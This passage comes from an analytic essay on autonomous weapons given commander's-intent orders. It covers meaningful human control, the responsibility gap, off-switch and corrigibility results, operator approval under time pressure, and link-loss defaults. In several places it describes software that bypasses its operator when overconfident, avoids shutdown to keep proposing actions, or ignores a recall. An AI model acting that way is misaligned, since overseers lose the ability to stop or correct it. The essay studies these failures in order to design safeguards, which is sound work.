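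The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may matter more to intent orders than the choice of verb. The limits that would most affect latitude to substitute are restrictions, such as the ICRC's rule on objects that are military by nature. The experts can still write such restrictions into the instrument, but supporters can't cite the new mandate as a commitment to include any.

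Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Switzerland has a point, since the group now has the task of producing an instrument, but the United States and Russia can each still veto a binding one.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as they did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States and Russia never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could complicate joint operations. If it allowed these weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, a Belgian officer might be unable to let a weapon add the ferry to its targets, while an American officer at the next crossing could do so as long as the weapon was approved under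 Directive 3000.09 and the order was lawful.

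## Whether following intent counts as human control, and who answers for errors

National policies and the Geneva drafts require human judgment or control, but they don't define it for a weapon that is out of contact. If control means being able to steer or stop the weapon, the commander at the river loses it when the radio link fails, whatever the order was. Some philosophers instead define control by whether a machine's behaviour changes as people's reasons change. By that definition, a weapon that follows intent could be under better control than one that follows a list.

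### Tracking and tracing

The fullest version of this idea comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails to respond to reasons. Someone who acts because of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines, and a system has to meet both:

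- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

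The same test applies at the river. The weapon should strike the vehicles if the enemy is about to bridge the river, and hold fire if the enemy has given up. A weapon that follows the order literally and chases the withdrawing vehicles fails the second half, because it responds to the presence of vehicles much as the software responded to snow. A weapon given the order's purpose can pass both halves.

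This theory offers the strongest philosophical support for intent orders because it doesn't require anyone to steer the machine. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, which applies the theory to self-driving cars, concludes that people can count as in control "by merely having those systems reliably aligned to their (moral) reasons".

The support has limits, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and nobody appears to have published a test of whether a weapon follows its commander's intent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that designers can improve tracking by simplifying a machine's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. A literal order limited to one hour and 300 metres simplifies a weapon's surroundings in a similar way. A weapon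 can also track bad reasons. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls that attack and is therefore guilty of it.

Tracing does not require a radio link either. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible, because the driver chose to drink. Responsibility for a strike at 04:10 could likewise go back to the launch at 02:00, as long as the commander could understand then what the weapon might do.

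Tracing is fairly easy when the weapon has a list of five vehicles, even if it may spare some of them. Letting it substitute other targets could improve tracking but makes tracing harder, because the commander then has to understand how the weapon will interpret "crossing" and "supplies" in situations nobody has thought of.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the theory leaves open whether someone must know only how a system typically behaves or must have expert knowledge of its inner logic. A commander who knows that the weapon sometimes attacks boats might meet the first requirement, but hardly any commander would meet the second for a complex weapon. A reasonable standard would be to know what kinds of object the weapon may attack and how often it gets each kind wrong.

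The tracing condition also requires the same person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition. A regulation that makes the commander responsible doesn't fix this, because it doesn't give the commander the programmers' knowledge.

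### Whose intent counts

An order's purpose is only one of the reasons a weapon might track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place reasons on a scale by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The scale runs from immediate intentions, such as steering right, through plans, such as getting home, to the norms and values of a whole society. At the river, "destroy these five vehicles" is close to an immediate intention, "keep the crossing closed" is a plan, and the ban on attacking civilians is a norm.

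They illustrate the scale with a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car was not designed to slow down and stop when the driver failed to respond to its warnings. It fulfilled the driver's immediate wish for the car to drive itself, but not the more distant wish to arrive safely. A weapon fails in the same way when it pursues vehicles that no longer matter.

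Kozlovski quotes a rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose for such conflicts: the system should act on an immediate reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her car but fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes control back. At the river, the rule would stop the weapon from striking vehicles when doing so no longer serves the plan. It would also protect the ferry's passengers, because the norm against attacking civilians is more distant than the plan to close the crossing. But the rule works only if the weapon detects the conflict, which it won't do if it mistakes families for soldiers.

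The rule restrains the weapon but can also lead it to act. When an immediate reason no longer applies, the system acts on the next one along the scale, as Lucy's car does when it takes over. Once the vehicles have gone, the next reason is the plan to keep the crossing closed, so the weapon would look for other ways to keep it closed. A commander who wants the weapon only to refrain from acting has to add that limit separately.

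More distant reasons also tend to belong to other people, such as the commander's superior or the government. If those reasons always took priority, a weapon could refuse its own commander's strike for the sake of the government's diplomacy. Refusing would be right if the strike were unlawful, but an army could hardly function if every weapon acted on its own interpretation of foreign policy. Someone with enough authority has to settle such conflicts before launch and state their decision in the order.

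Another objection is that people's reasons can be bad. Suppose the commander wants the ferry sunk because of a grudge against the town. A weapon that sinks it is tracking the commander's motive, but there is no good reason for the strike. Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system has to track normative reasons, meaning considerations that actually count for or against an action. This is a problem for intent orders, because an intent is what somebody wants. To meet this standard, a weapon would have to judge whether its commander's purpose was good, which is more authority than most supporters want to give it.

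Even good reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski borrows an example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Suppose a bus stops among the vehicles, and waiting twenty minutes would make its passengers safer but might let one supply truck across. Two conscientious commanders could decide differently without either being wrong. The weapon then has no right answer to track, and Kozlovski finds that existing proposals for tracking don't solve the problem. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option. A commander could do that before launch by ordering the weapon to wait up to thirty minutes for any bus. If the software sets the waiting time instead, it is unclear whose commitment that would be.

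### Three roles for people

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini define control by what people have to do, so a weapon's good performance alone can't meet their standard. They give people three roles. As a fail-safe, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. As the bearer of accountability, a person is in a position where a court could fairly convict them if the weapon's actions amounted to a crime. As a moral agent, a person makes the decisions about who lives and dies.

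The case for a human fail-safe is that machines make different kinds of mistakes from people. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software got it to mistake school buses for ostriches, and turtles for rifles. A weapon might therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still make some that any soldier would avoid.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the targets unless states agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. For a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, for example, a supervisor with a veto might be enough. They rule out weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement after launch, unless the weapons operate for so short a time and in so small an area that a person has in effect chosen the targets.

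They apply this to missiles that need no guidance after launch. Someone who fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles work out among themselves which tank each will hit. But they think the British Brimstone missile makes the choice when it searches an area for anything that fits its target description. An early version of Brimstone worked only in that mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent request for a version that let a person select the target.

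The five bridging vehicles resemble the line of tanks, so a weapon whose only discretion is to spare some of them could be acceptable. The resemblance weakens if the weapon circles for four hours, since Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a reason for closer human control. They would not allow the ferry strike. On their account, a weapon free to substitute targets could track its commander's reasons better than any other and still fail, because good tracking cannot make up for the absence of a person.

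Supporters of intent orders can reply that people are often poor fail-safes. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that supervisors tend to trust machines too much, and in Minab users reportedly ignored a warning that their target information was out of date. Their rule could also lead to more civilian deaths, because without a radio link the commander would have to leave the weapon behind and might shell the riverbank instead. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not find this decisive, because they base their account mainly on duties rather than on comparing likely deaths. But anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters a great deal would want to know what the commander would do without the weapon.

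### Whether moral judgment can be written as rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) doubt that any weapon could exercise moral judgment, however good its software. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument in three steps:

1. To exercise moral judgment, a weapon would need that judgment in the form of rules.
2. Moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules.
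3. So a weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second step they draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Something similar happens when the bridging vehicles withdraw, so McDowell's point also counts against literal orders. Critics of intent orders can answer that under a literal order the weapon only has to recognise a vehicle, and the moral judgment stays with the person who wrote the list, whereas a weapon allowed to decide whether to sink a ferry has to make that judgment itself.

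The first step now looks weak. *Should we stop killer robots?* pointed out that machines can learn from examples without anyone writing down the principles. Language models have since made this reply much stronger, because they interpret ambiguous requests without anyone having written the rules for doing so. This doesn't show that they have learned good moral judgment, and their record in wargames is not reassuring. But it means that whether machines can learn such judgment has to be tested, whereas Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would hold however good the technology became.

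The post also gives a reply that works even if machines can never exercise moral judgment. Suppose a soldier with sound judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time because of slowness and confusion, while a weapon with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would pick 15 more wrong targets than the weapon, and it would be hard to justify using the soldier to the people harmed in those 15 attacks.

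Purves and colleagues concede some of this and add a second argument, that killing in war should be done for the right reasons. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who has no moral feelings. Even if the soldier attacked only legitimate targets, most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy. They argue that an autonomous weapon is similar because it has no moral reasons for what it does. They accept that this objection could be outweighed if the weapons were morally much better than soldiers.

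*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, and that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to a soldier who might. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) also rejects the argument as unsound.

Supporters of intent orders also reply that the weapon carries out the commander's reasons and needs none of its own. This works for the five listed vehicles, because the commander had a reason to destroy each of them, but not for the ferry, because a reason to close the crossing does not by itself give the commander a reason to sink a particular boat with particular people on it.

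Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, raise a related objection on behalf of enemy soldiers. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, so a commander cannot transfer the privilege of targeting them to a robot. If so, the crews of military landing craft, though lawful targets, could object to a weapon that added them to its list.

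### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes sacks of flour on a ferry's deck for ammunition and sinks the ferry with twelve civilians aboard. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible in such a case. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, the commander did not choose the ferry, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

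In a later paper, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow describes the weapons that concern him as ones that leave some uncertainty about what they will attack, and why, even when they work perfectly. A weapon that may substitute one target for another creates this uncertainty. A weapon with a list of five vehicles creates much less, so Sparrow's argument applies more strongly to intent orders than to literal ones.

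The usual reply is correct that a chain of human decisions always exists. Someone wrote the software, someone tested it, officials approved it, and a commander gave the order. But contributing to a death is not the same as being to blame for it. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and each person in the chain may have acted reasonably on what they knew. Schieman has the opposite worry to Sparrow's, that many people will share the blame for wrongful killing by machines acting on their behalf. A long chain is not reassuring in itself, either. *Crimes of Dispassion* lists "systems of diffused responsibility" among the common features of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide.

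It also matters which of Kozlovski's three kinds of responsibility is missing. Accountability means being a fit target for blame or punishment, answerability means being able to explain and justify what happened, and attributability means that the act reflects the person's values. The river commander can explain the decision to launch but not why the software misidentified flour as ammunition. A record of the weapon's processing might explain part of that error, but it would not by itself make the commander blameworthy. The sinking reveals little about the commander's values unless the commander was careless about who used the ferry.

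People also kill civilians by honest mistake, and then there may be nobody to blame either. If a careful lieutenant had made the same error about the flour, a court might well acquit. But the court could ask what the lieutenant saw and why they fired, and could conclude that the mistake was honest. When the weapon makes the error, an inquiry can question people only about earlier decisions. Sparrow's argument is therefore stronger as an objection that nobody made the decision to fire than as an objection that nobody is punished.

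The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that a useful military robot would have to respond appropriately when people blame it. That might help engineers correct its behaviour, but the passengers' relatives would still have no one who could answer for the deaths. The state could compensate them whether or not anyone was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini think compensation should not replace criminal trials, because it repairs harm but does not condemn a person's conduct as a conviction does.

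### Why command responsibility fits badly

Armies already have a legal doctrine for holding commanders responsible for what others do. Miller explains in *Command Responsibility* that commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, report and punish them. If a captain ignored a lieutenant's threats to sink a civilian ferry and the lieutenant then deliberately sank it, a court could convict them both.

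Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A weapon cannot have the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, so when it sinks the ferry by itself, there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The duty to punish makes no sense either, because grounding the weapon or demanding a software update are repairs rather than punishments.

Miller, an American military lawyer, proposes using the doctrine to define meaningful human control instead. Commanders don't control every shot their soldiers fire, so Miller requires only the control that responsible command needs. Commanders must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected. A commander who neglected these duties could be held accountable even for a strike that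 nobody foresaw.

This is a workable standard of care, but the minimum restrictions don't limit the type of target. An order covering two kilometres of river until 06:00 could satisfy them even with the ferry inside the area. The duty to investigate afterwards would not help the twelve passengers, although it might prevent a similar error.

Prosecutors could also charge the commander directly for the decision to launch, even if no subordinate committed a crime. This case would depend on what the commander knew at 02:00. The case would be strong if the commander knew that families used the ferry at night and expected the weapon to attack it anyway. If the commander never asked, the failure might be negligence or recklessness, and courts would have to decide whether that was enough for a war crime. The United Nations mission on Minab relied on recklessness in its finding about the school strike.

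### Who could be blamed for the ferry

The table applies each view to the sinking. Several of these writers were not discussing blame for a particular strike, so the entries show what their views seem to imply.

| View | Who could be blamed | For what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Someone who understood the weapon's limits and their own responsibility, perhaps the commander; possibly nobody | Launching it despite errors they could foresee |
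| Immediate and distant reasons (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio) | The designers, and whoever set the order's priorities | Letting the plan to close the crossing override the duty to spare civilians |
| Three human roles (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | Whoever allowed a launch that nobody could stop | Leaving the weapon without a fail-safe, even if it had harmed no one |
| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Those who chose to deploy it | Giving a decision about life and death to a machine that cannot act for moral reasons |
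| Responsibility gap (Sparrow) | Nobody for the choice of the ferry | This is the reason not to use the weapon |
| Human chain | Engineers, testers, officials and the commander | Each for their own mistakes, such as hiding an error rate or ignoring one |
| Command responsibility (Miller) | Nobody under the usual doctrine; the commander under Miller's standard | Failing to understand, restrict or investigate the weapon |

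Blame can depend as much on the facts as on the theory. Suppose tests had shown that a third of the ferry trips the weapon flagged as military were civilian. If the commander read that figure and launched anyway, the commander would be to blame under most of these views. If the manufacturer left it out of the manual, much of the blame would shift to the manufacturer. If the figure was in an appendix that nobody at headquarters opened, the commander and staff would be at fault for not looking, and perhaps so would the officials who approved a manual with the figure in such an obscure place. If the tests were thorough and the error was one in a million, there may be nobody to blame, much as with an honest human mistake.

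Suppose instead that the weapon wrongly holds fire. It spares the vehicles at 03:00, but they return at 05:00, and enemy troops cross and kill refugees on the west bank. The enemy committed that crime. The commander who gave the weapon latitude to refrain would have to explain the decision to superiors and might lose command, but would probably not face a war crimes trial. Criminal law therefore gives commanders much more reason to worry about a wrongful strike than about wrongly holding fire, even if holding fire leads to more deaths.

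## Setting limits: when the weapon must hold fire, ask or stop

A commander who fears wrongful strikes more than missed ones can accept a fairly simple compromise in which people list everything the weapon may attack. The software may then use the order's purpose to hold fire on listed targets, but never to attack anything else.

### Narrowing an order without widening it

An authorisation sets the targets, the area, the period, the munitions and the most civilian harm the commander will accept. Under the compromise, the weapon may hold back, for example by sparing a vehicle, waiting for a bus to leave or applying a lower harm limit. It may not add a ferry to the targets, extend the deadline or raise the harm limit, however much that would help to close the crossing.

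Supporters of intent orders get a weapon that can give up a pointless pursuit, but it can't strike the ferry or take any less harmful alternative that nobody listed, such as blocking the track to the landing. Critics get a human decision behind every target, but they must accept that software interprets the purpose when it cancels a strike, and that an enemy may learn to trigger the cancellation.

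The rule is only as strict as the list, since a vague enough entry would cover the ferry.

It also matters whether the weapon or the commander ruled out a target. If the weapon spares the vehicles at 03:00 and they return at 05:00, it may strike them, because the commander's authorisation still covers them. But if the commander took one vehicle off the list by radio because it was carrying prisoners, only a person should be able to put it back.

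Striking fewer targets can be worse than striking them all. Suppose the commander decided that destroying five enemy vehicles justified some risk to a family in a nearby house. If the weapon strikes only the vehicle beside the house, the family faces the same risk and the enemy still has four vehicles. The commander therefore has to state which strikes are justified on their own and which only as part of the set.

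### The off-switch game

The compromise settles what the weapon may attack, but not when it should consult someone first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version of that problem. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action would be.

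Call the action's value to the person U, which is negative if the action does harm. Acting immediately is worth the average of U over everything the robot considers possible, written E[U]. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can never be the worst choice, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

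Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the person's answer then gives the robot information it lacks.

In the river example, a strike counts as right if the commander would want it after seeing all the facts. A right strike is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −20. If the weapon's software estimates a 0.97 chance that a strike is right, the expected value of striking is 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37. A well-informed commander would allow the right strikes and refuse the others, so the expected value of waiting for the commander's decision is 0.97.

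### Strike, ask or hold fire

Asking takes time, and the target may escape meanwhile. Let c be the cost of asking, measured in right strikes, and p the chance that the strike is right. The three choices are then worth:

- strike: p − 20(1 − p)
- hold fire: 0
- ask a reliable person: p − c

Striking is better than holding fire only if p is above 20/21, or about 0.95. Asking is better than striking if c is below 20(1 − p), which is 0.6 at p = 0.97, and better than holding fire if c is below p. In the table, c is 0.1.

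| Chance the strike is right | Strike | Ask | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −18.95 | −0.05 | Hold fire |
| 0.50 | −9.50 | 0.40 | Ask |
| 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.80 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.87 | Ask |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Strike |

These calculations apply only to targets that a person has already listed. The weapon would not be allowed to sink the ferry, even at a score of 0.999, because no one has listed it.

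The calculation also depends on the software's estimate being accurate. If the software estimates a probability of 0.97 but is right only 90% of the time, each strike is worth −1.1 on average, not the calculated 0.37. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

The figure of 20 reflects a judgment about how much civilian harm matters. If the penalty for a wrong strike were 5, the weapon could fire at any probability above 0.83, and if it were 100, only above 0.99. At p = 0.97, striking scores better than holding fire as long as the penalty is less than about 32, so whoever enters 20 instead of 40 has decided that a 3% chance of a wrong strike is acceptable. The same penalty applies whether a wrong strike hits an abandoned lorry or a full bus, unless someone sets separate ones.

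If the penalty for a wrong strike is fixed at 20 and a right strike is worth 1, the weapon needs 0.95 confidence to fire. Doubling the value of a right strike lowers that threshold to 0.91, so civilians are less protected when the military advantage is greater. A compromise would let the software raise the threshold when the military advantage shrinks but never lower it. A named person should set the threshold for each class of target.

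### Where deference breaks down

The off-switch result assumes a rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. Operators are more reliable than that, but suppose they catch every wrong strike and also mistakenly refuse one right strike in ten. Even if asking carries no penalty, it is then worth 0.9p. At p = 0.97 that is 0.87, well above the 0.37 for striking. At p = 0.999 it is 0.90, against 0.98 for striking, so software that simply maximises its score would bypass the operator. If the 0.999 is a mistake, the software would bypass the operator when the operator is most needed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which allows for imperfectly rational people, also makes the machine's uncertainty a condition for leaving its off switch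 alone.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, examine two more assumptions: that there is only one decision and that asking carries no penalty. In their example, a machine has 100 rounds in which to propose actions, one worth −1 and another worth 1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. The machine can infer only that this action was bad, so it scores higher by staying on and proposing the other. They fix this by giving the person a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. At the river, an operator likewise needs one command for "not that vehicle" and another for "come home", and the weapon must not treat the second as a judgment about its latest target.

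The person also has to know enough to answer well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a human and an AI assistant each have information the other lacks. In one example, the assistant has code for deleting files that suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average is 1.75, mainly because the old-version code does little damage on the wrong system.

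The weapon and its commander are in a similar position, since the weapon's camera may show a bus while only the commander knows that a friendly brigade arrives at 07:00. Garber and colleagues prove that one side can safely make the whole decision if the other can pass on everything it has observed. Partial communication never worsens the best achievable result, but it can make the machine defer less. A request to strike should therefore include the image and the reasons for the strike, not just a target number. A rule that the weapon must always ask will sometimes lead to a worse result, as in the file example, but this is easier to accept for a weapon because its mistakes can't be undone.

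According to *New paper*, a post by the AI safety research institute MIRI, Ryan Carey argues from these problems that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions than the machine's entire set of probabilities being right. For example, it could depend on one small, verified module working correctly. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of what could happen otherwise. Commanders recall a unit after a situation calms down, but its software treats the recall as contradicting an order to "defend at all costs" and carries on.

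So the off-switch result gives a strong reason to have the weapon ask, but it is a poor basis for making sure the weapon stops. A separate check that the planning software cannot change or outweigh should enforce the recall, the target list and the expiry time, and it should be able to block a strike.

### Approval under time pressure

When a weapon asks a person for approval, that person can add useful information only if they have time to look at the evidence. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security lists automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), fatigue and overload among the reasons an operator's power to intervene can become largely symbolic.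 *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) adds that the way software presents a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it.

These are expert arguments, not measurements of how many bad strikes operators catch, but an example shows why speed matters. Suppose an operator needs five minutes to check a target properly, and several weapons send a total of 60 requests an hour. The operator can check 12 and approves the other 48 unread. If the weapons are right 90% of the time, and a correct strike is worth 1, a wrong strike −20 and holding fire 0, the average request is worth 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.7. That is a little better than the −1.1 with no operator but much worse than holding fire, even though a human approved every strike.

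The operator would have to check more than 55% of the requests to do better than holding fire, so the weapons could send no more than 21 requests an hour. A cap on requests is therefore a real limit on the weapons, and a reviewer can ask how the commander chose it.

How the weapon treats an unanswered request matters even more. If silence counts as a refusal, and the operator doesn't answer the 48 unchecked requests, the average request is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The operator would lose many right strikes, but would no longer approve any wrong ones by default. A ship under missile attack can't use this rule, because its crew may die while the request waits.

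### When the link fails

Once the link fails, the weapon can't ask the commander for a decision, and the commander can't recall it. The weapon's default behavior after losing the link may therefore matter more than any other setting.

The termination clause in Directive 3000.09 suggests that a weapon should stop, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The evacuation vehicle instead exceeded its 5% limit and drove on. Hepworth and colleagues describe this as "a failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy". A fail-safe normally puts a machine into the state where it can do least harm. For the vehicle, that may have meant driving on, because the casualty could have died beside the fallen tree. A weapon usually does least harm by holding fire, unless someone depends on the strike for protection.

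Stopping has a serious military drawback, though. Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts off the operator, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If such drones turned back whenever they lost the signal, Russia could protect each valuable target by placing a jammer beside it.

This argument is stronger the more recently a person made the decision. If an operator selects a vehicle and loses the signal ten seconds before impact, the drone is carrying out a decision the operator has just made, but a weapon that loses contact at 02:10 and strikes at 05:00 is acting on a judgment almost three hours old.

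The earlier figures give a rough idea of how much value stopping loses. With a working link and p = 0.97, asking was worth 0.87. Without the link, striking a listed target is worth 0.37 and stopping is worth 0. Jamming therefore loses 0.50 whichever default the commander chose, and stopping loses the other 0.37. But if the weapon is right only 90% of the time, stopping avoids a loss of 1.1. A commander unsure whether the weapon is right 97% or 90% of the time would need to be about 75% confident in the higher figure before letting it continue. An enemy who jams the radio may well be using decoys too, which makes the lower figure more likely.

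| Default when the link fails | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at once | Protection from the weapon | People who depend on the strike lose its protection |
| Finish only strikes that a person confirmed minutes ago | Protection after those minutes | The scene changes just before impact |
| Continue with the list until the order expires | Freedom from recalls and human checks | Mistakes that nobody can stop |
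| Relax the limits to serve the purpose | A way to trigger the weapon's extra freedom | Strikes that nobody authorised |

The compromise rules out the last of these. An enemy might even want the weapon to have the extra freedom, if that let the enemy lure the weapon into attacking civilians.

At the river, the most permissive default that seems defensible is to let the weapon finish recently confirmed strikes, because a bus or a boatload of families can appear within minutes. Letting it continue until the order expires would make more sense against warships in an empty stretch of sea. If refugees on the west bank depend on the crossing staying closed, the commander has a reason to take more risk with the weapon, but a better reason to assign other forces that jamming can't stop.

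"Stop" needs a definition as well. A flying weapon can't stay in the air indefinitely, so someone has to decide before launch whether it returns, lands or crashes, and where. The order should also state how long a break in the signal counts as a lost link. Otherwise, a two-second dropout might end the mission.

### Records for the reviewer

The directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. For an intent order, auditing a strike means being able to reconstruct both what people authorised and how the weapon interpreted it. A reviewer would need:

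- the commander's original words, the version the software used, and every later change to the limits;
- who approved each target, when, and how old the evidence was;
- who set the cost of a wrong strike, and why;
- the sensor data, the estimated probability and the software version for each decision, including decisions to hold fire;
- the times at which the link failed and returned, and every message that did not get through;
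- what the operator saw on the screen, how long the operator had, and how many requests the operator refused.

Decisions to hold fire are easy to overlook because they leave no damage to investigate. Without a record of them, a reviewer can't tell whether the weapon spared the vehicles because they had withdrawn or because a decoy fooled it. The record also helps to check the software's confidence ratings. Among 100 targets rated at 0.97, about three should turn out to be wrong. If ten are wrong, the true figure is probably nearer 0.90, and the commander should withdraw the latitude until engineers have corrected the estimates.

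Refusal rates help to show whether operators check requests before approving them. An operator who approved all 200 requests may have been shown only valid targets, or may have approved them without looking. Trainers can find out by slipping known wrong targets into exercises and counting how many the operator rejects.

In the evacuation story, the vehicle reviews its own mission afterwards, partly to improve its future performance. An investigator would also need the raw data, because the same error could affect both a weapon's decision and its explanation of that decision. The data should preferably come from a recorder that the planning software can't edit.

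Many of these weapons also destroy themselves on impact. If the link is down at that moment, the record of the last decision is lost unless a nearby aircraft received it. An inquiry into a strike at 04:10 might then have only what people wrote down before the launch at 02:00.
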